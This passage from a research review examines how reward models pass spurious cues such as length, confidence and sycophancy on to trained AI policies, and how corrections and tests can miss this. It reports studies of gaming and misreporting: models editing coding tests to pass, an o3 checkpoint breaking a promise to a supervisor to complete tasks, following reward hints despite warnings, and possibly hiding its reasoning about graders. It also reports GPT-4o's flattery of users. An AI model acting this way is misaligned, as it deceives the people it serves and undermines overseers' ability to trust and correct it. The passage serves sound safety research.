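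A judge then compared the answers chosen with and without each correction, adjusting for length. With the fitted curve, the corrected choices won significantly more than half the time for two reward models and significantly less than half for two others, but every win rate was within 2 points of 50%. With projection, they won 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four reward models but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

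This is good evidence that a correction can pass one test and fail in use. It is weaker evidence that fixed test sets are the reason, because a test set with several answers per prompt would have revealed the remaining length bias. The researchers did not measure confidence or other cues in the chosen answers, so the failures could come from either substitution or overcorrection.

### The survey of 30 remedies

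None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed gives the evidence needed to certify success. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these (projection and the fitted curve) comes from the new tests. Another twelve report better answers from the corrected policy but do not measure enough other cues to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen do not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in a policy's answers.

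A remedy that lacks this evidence has not necessarily failed. Twelve of the remedies improved quality by some measure, and a developer may not care about a small change in another cue if the answers are better. The standard is also strict, since a remedy is certified as a success only if no other spurious cue changes.

Some remedies may have replaced one cue with another. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted preference pairs to reduce length bias, accuracy on one group of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to their method giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The new reward model may have replaced a preference for length with a preference for refusing, or it may just have lost useful information about when a long answer is right. Nobody trained a policy on it, so its effect on behavior is unknown.

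### Recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction do the following:

- Use the reward model with and without the correction, in best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run, and compare the quality of the answers. The judge should not share the reward's criteria.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever cue the correction targets.
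- Repeat the comparison with two or more starting policies from different lines of models.
- Report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction.
- If quality does not improve, try weaker versions of the correction.
- Fit the correction on more than one dataset, for example one with human labels and one with AI labels.

A simulation shows why the choice of dataset matters. The simulated reward included both a cue and the cue's square, so the reward's slope depended on how much of the cue was present. When the cue averaged 0 in the dataset, the estimated weight to remove was 1.0. When it averaged −1.5, the estimate was −1.4, so "removing" the cue added to its reward. The same method led to harmful substitution with the first dataset and to success with side effects with the second.

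These checks cost more than running a benchmark but need not be expensive. The researchers ran each experiment on a single rented GPU or through a paid API for a hosted model.

### How far the evidence reaches

The full demonstration used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Other work provides some support. In 2025, Miao and colleagues applied a similar length penalty to three larger models with a different reward model, and answer quality still declined late in training. They attributed this to overly cautious refusals, which the penalty does not address. However, they showed these refusals only through examples and did not compare how often policies trained with and without the penalty produced them.

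A correlation between two cues is not enough to predict that one will replace the other. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which, according to other users, the poster had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. The experiment found no significant change in sycophancy under a length penalty, although this correlation suggests an increase. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment measured sycophancy differently, by counting how often the policy gave up a right answer under pressure. Still, the result is a reason to measure each cue in the trained policy rather than infer it from correlations.

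A developer who measures length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution only among those three, because the policy could have moved toward a cue that nobody measured. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested the reward model in the experiment in 2026, they found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong language model judged to make answers worse, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from an official.

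*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to extend the list of penalized flaws during training. A language model receives the current list and samples of the policy's answers, labeled as higher-scoring or lower-scoring, and looks for new flaws that appear only in the higher-scoring answers. This could catch a substitute cue soon after it emerges, but each new penalty could also push the policy toward another one.

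### Is best-of-n enough?

Best-of-n is a useful first check because it takes little compute and can reveal failures like those of the fitted curve. Passing it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning will be safe, because a cue that best-of-n barely amplifies can still become common in training, as in the earlier example with lists.

A developer can get closer to the trained policy by drawing one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. As n grows, this method converges to the best policy under the KL penalty, but it needs a very large n when that policy favors rare answers.

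Neither kind of selection changes the policy's weights, so neither can show how training on some prompts affects answers to others. In the length-penalty experiment, the policy trained on UltraFeedback prompts and got worse at trivia questions, which were not part of its training. Best-of-n on the training prompts could have shown shorter and more confident answers, but only a training run could have shown the drop in trivia accuracy.

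## Does the trained model come to pursue the cue as a goal?

There is little evidence that a trained model comes to pursue an inherited cue as a goal. In the deployed cases OpenAI has described, the reward favored a behavior and the model learned it. Some models adjust their behavior to what they have learned about a grader's preferences, but they seem to pursue the grader's approval rather than any particular cue.

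### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

A policy can come to favor a cue because the reward favors it. But even if the reward is right throughout training, the policy may learn a different goal that earns the same reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can learn to pursue a cue instead of the rewarded goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the right end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Preference pairs in which a cue and quality conflict can correct a reward model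 in a similar way.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes what the designers want, the objective they train on, and the objective that best describes the trained model's behavior. The reward is misspecified if the training objective differs from what the designers want, and the goal has misgeneralized if the model's behavior differs from the training objective.

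An inherited cue connects the two failures. If preferred answers are both more correct and more confident, a reward model may learn to reward confidence because its backbone encodes confidence more strongly than correctness. As with the CoinRun agent, the training data were right, but more than one rule fit them. However, once developers train a policy on the reward model's scores, the mistaken rule becomes the policy's training objective. A policy that learns to sound confident has learned that objective correctly, so the developers need to fix the reward.

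Fixing the reward may not be enough, because the policy also has a pretrained backbone. If longer answers were better on every training prompt, a policy trained on a perfect reward could still learn to write long answers to questions that need only one word. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a misspecified reward and goal misgeneralization can occur together.

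It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative in general. But OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favored answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labelers disagreed about such answers.

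### What separates a habit from a goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behavior by comparing two explanations of what a policy does. Write τ for the course of an episode, R for a possible reward function and d for a fixed policy that doesn't optimize anything, which they call a device. The two explanations give τ the probabilities

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R) and P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d),

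where the sums run over all reward functions and all devices. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in a new setting and the agent explanation gives its behavior the higher probability on average. The researchers calculated these probabilities for a small grid world. For a chatbot, the result would depend heavily on which reward functions count as plausible. A verbal tic perfectly maximizes a reward for using that word, but few people would call it a goal.

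A more practical test is to change the policy's circumstances and see how it responds. The table shows the responses we would expect if the policy is acting from habit, pursuing the cue itself, or pursuing reward and using the cue as a means to it.

| Change | Habit | Cue as goal | Reward as goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue stops earning reward | Continues | Continues | Continues until there is evidence of the change |
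| The usual way of producing the cue stops working | Repeats it or stops | Finds another way | Finds out what earns reward now |
| The cue has a cost | Ignores the cost | Weighs it against the cue | Weighs it against the reward |
| There is evidence that the grader now dislikes the cue | Continues | Continues | Drops the cue |

Persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal, because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed and a habit would persist too. Adaptation is better evidence, but only if it happens without further training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes retraining a reward model to resist known exploits. Reinforcement learning with the retrained model again led to reward hacking, mostly through different exploits. The policy could have found these through trial and error during training, even without a goal.

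One of the agents that Shah and colleagues studied comes closer to pursuing a cue. It had to visit colored spheres in an unknown order, and during training a partner often showed it the right one. The researchers then gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent skillfully followed the new partner past obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves, but it did not adapt to the reward. Still, it may have ignored the penalties rather than accepted them in order to keep following the partner.

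### Rewarded behaviors in ChatGPT

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted known biases in a judge and trained policies on its scores. Most policies learned to exploit the biases, but in two settings none did, perhaps because the rewarded behaviors were too rare for the policies to discover. The policies that exploited the biases did worse on benchmarks from the training domain than policies trained without the biases, though some hardly declined on general benchmarks.

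The best-known case in a deployed model is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why a model update increased sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

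A small shift in the weights of two reward signals can make flattery much more likely. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.8. Flattery loses 0.08 points overall if the signals are weighted 80% and 20%, but gains 0.03 if they are weighted 70% and 30%. At β = 0.05, this change makes the odds of flattery under the best policy about nine times as high.

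OpenAI does not attribute the change to a pretrained backbone. It does not say whether a learned reward model processed the ratings or, if one did, which pretrained model it was built on. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the ratings and the weight given to them could explain the change without any inherited flaw. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

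The episode also does not show that GPT-4o pursued approval as a goal, because users could have directly rewarded each of the behaviors OpenAI describes. OpenAI returned to an earlier version instead of testing how the sycophantic one would respond to evidence that a user disliked flattery.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a more harmless habit, ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin", mainly to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

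The habit also spread beyond the setting where it earned reward. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. A goal isn't needed to explain this persistence, because GPT-5.5's example answers for fine-tuning contained many goblins and gremlins, and its training began before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI does not explain why the reward favored these words, so it is unclear whether a pretrained backbone contributed.

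### Models that follow the grader

There is better evidence that some models pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models change their behavior when they learn something new about a grader, meaning the automated process that scores their outputs. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
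2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the tested model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies write code, and the researchers compare how often they use the style.

The result is a gap in log-odds,

gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

p₁ is how often the model uses the style when the grader supposedly prefers it, and p₂ is how often it does so when users supposedly prefer it. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more often than users'. The comparison sets the grader against users because a model whose goal is to help users could otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too. The documents never describe AI models following either preference, so the tested model has no examples in them to imitate.

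The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep its word or break it to complete the task. The documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks but leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

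| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the drop in that rate when it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

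Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to pass coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in how often the model used a certain coding style was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In the version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, up from 2. The documents did not mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them cannot easily explain these increases.

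A model like this could adopt an inherited cue as a means to reward rather than as a goal. It would only need to learn that a reward model favors the cue, and it might drop the cue after learning that the reward model had changed. But these experiments did not involve a cue known to come from a reward model's backbone. They also cover only one production training run and mostly short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method is also imperfect. It found that a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training of that model.

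An earlier experiment looked more directly at reward model biases. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used similar documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. A model can therefore turn a description of such preferences into behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, a policy receives scores rather than a description of the reward model's flaws, so it would have to infer them or learn about them from other training text. The experiment cannot show how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about these preferences.

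To test whether a policy pursues the cue as a goal, one could train it on a reward model with a known inherited preference, such as one for confident wording, without describing the preference to the policy. One could then fine-tune copies of the policy on opposite claims about what graders like, which would show whether its confident wording depends on expected reward. If it doesn't, blocking the policy's usual confident phrases could help distinguish a habit of using those phrases from pursuit of confident wording as a goal.

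*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests whether a model seeks reward even when doing so has bad consequences for the model. The instructions ask for one kind of number, while a hint indicates that another kind earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It even followed hints written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. Warning the model that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint did not completely stop it from doing so. However, the model often reasoned that the warning was a bluff, so it may not have expected any bad consequences. Commenters disagree about whether the model wanted immediate reward or had some longer-term aim.

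### Graded tasks and everyday use

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that most unwanted behaviors in everyday use are reflexes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can explain why a stylistic trick doesn't work on a particular user and then use it again, whereas a model pursuing that user's approval would stop. But in some graded tasks, models try another exploit when one fails. Nostalgebraist suggests that models recognize situations that look graded and pursue reward mainly in those situations.

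This would explain why the same model can seem helpful in conversation and ruthless in a test. But the evidence about everyday use comes largely from personal experience. One of Højmark's co-authors objected in the comments that models also regularly hack rewards in ordinary coding work.

In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a research post published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for written reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond what the task describes. Such reasoning became more common during o3's capabilities training. In recent samples from deployed models, they confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with the coding tool Codex and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

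These low rates fit nostalgebraist's account, but they cover only reasoning that a model writes out. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the share of o3's answers with written reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released version. The researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.
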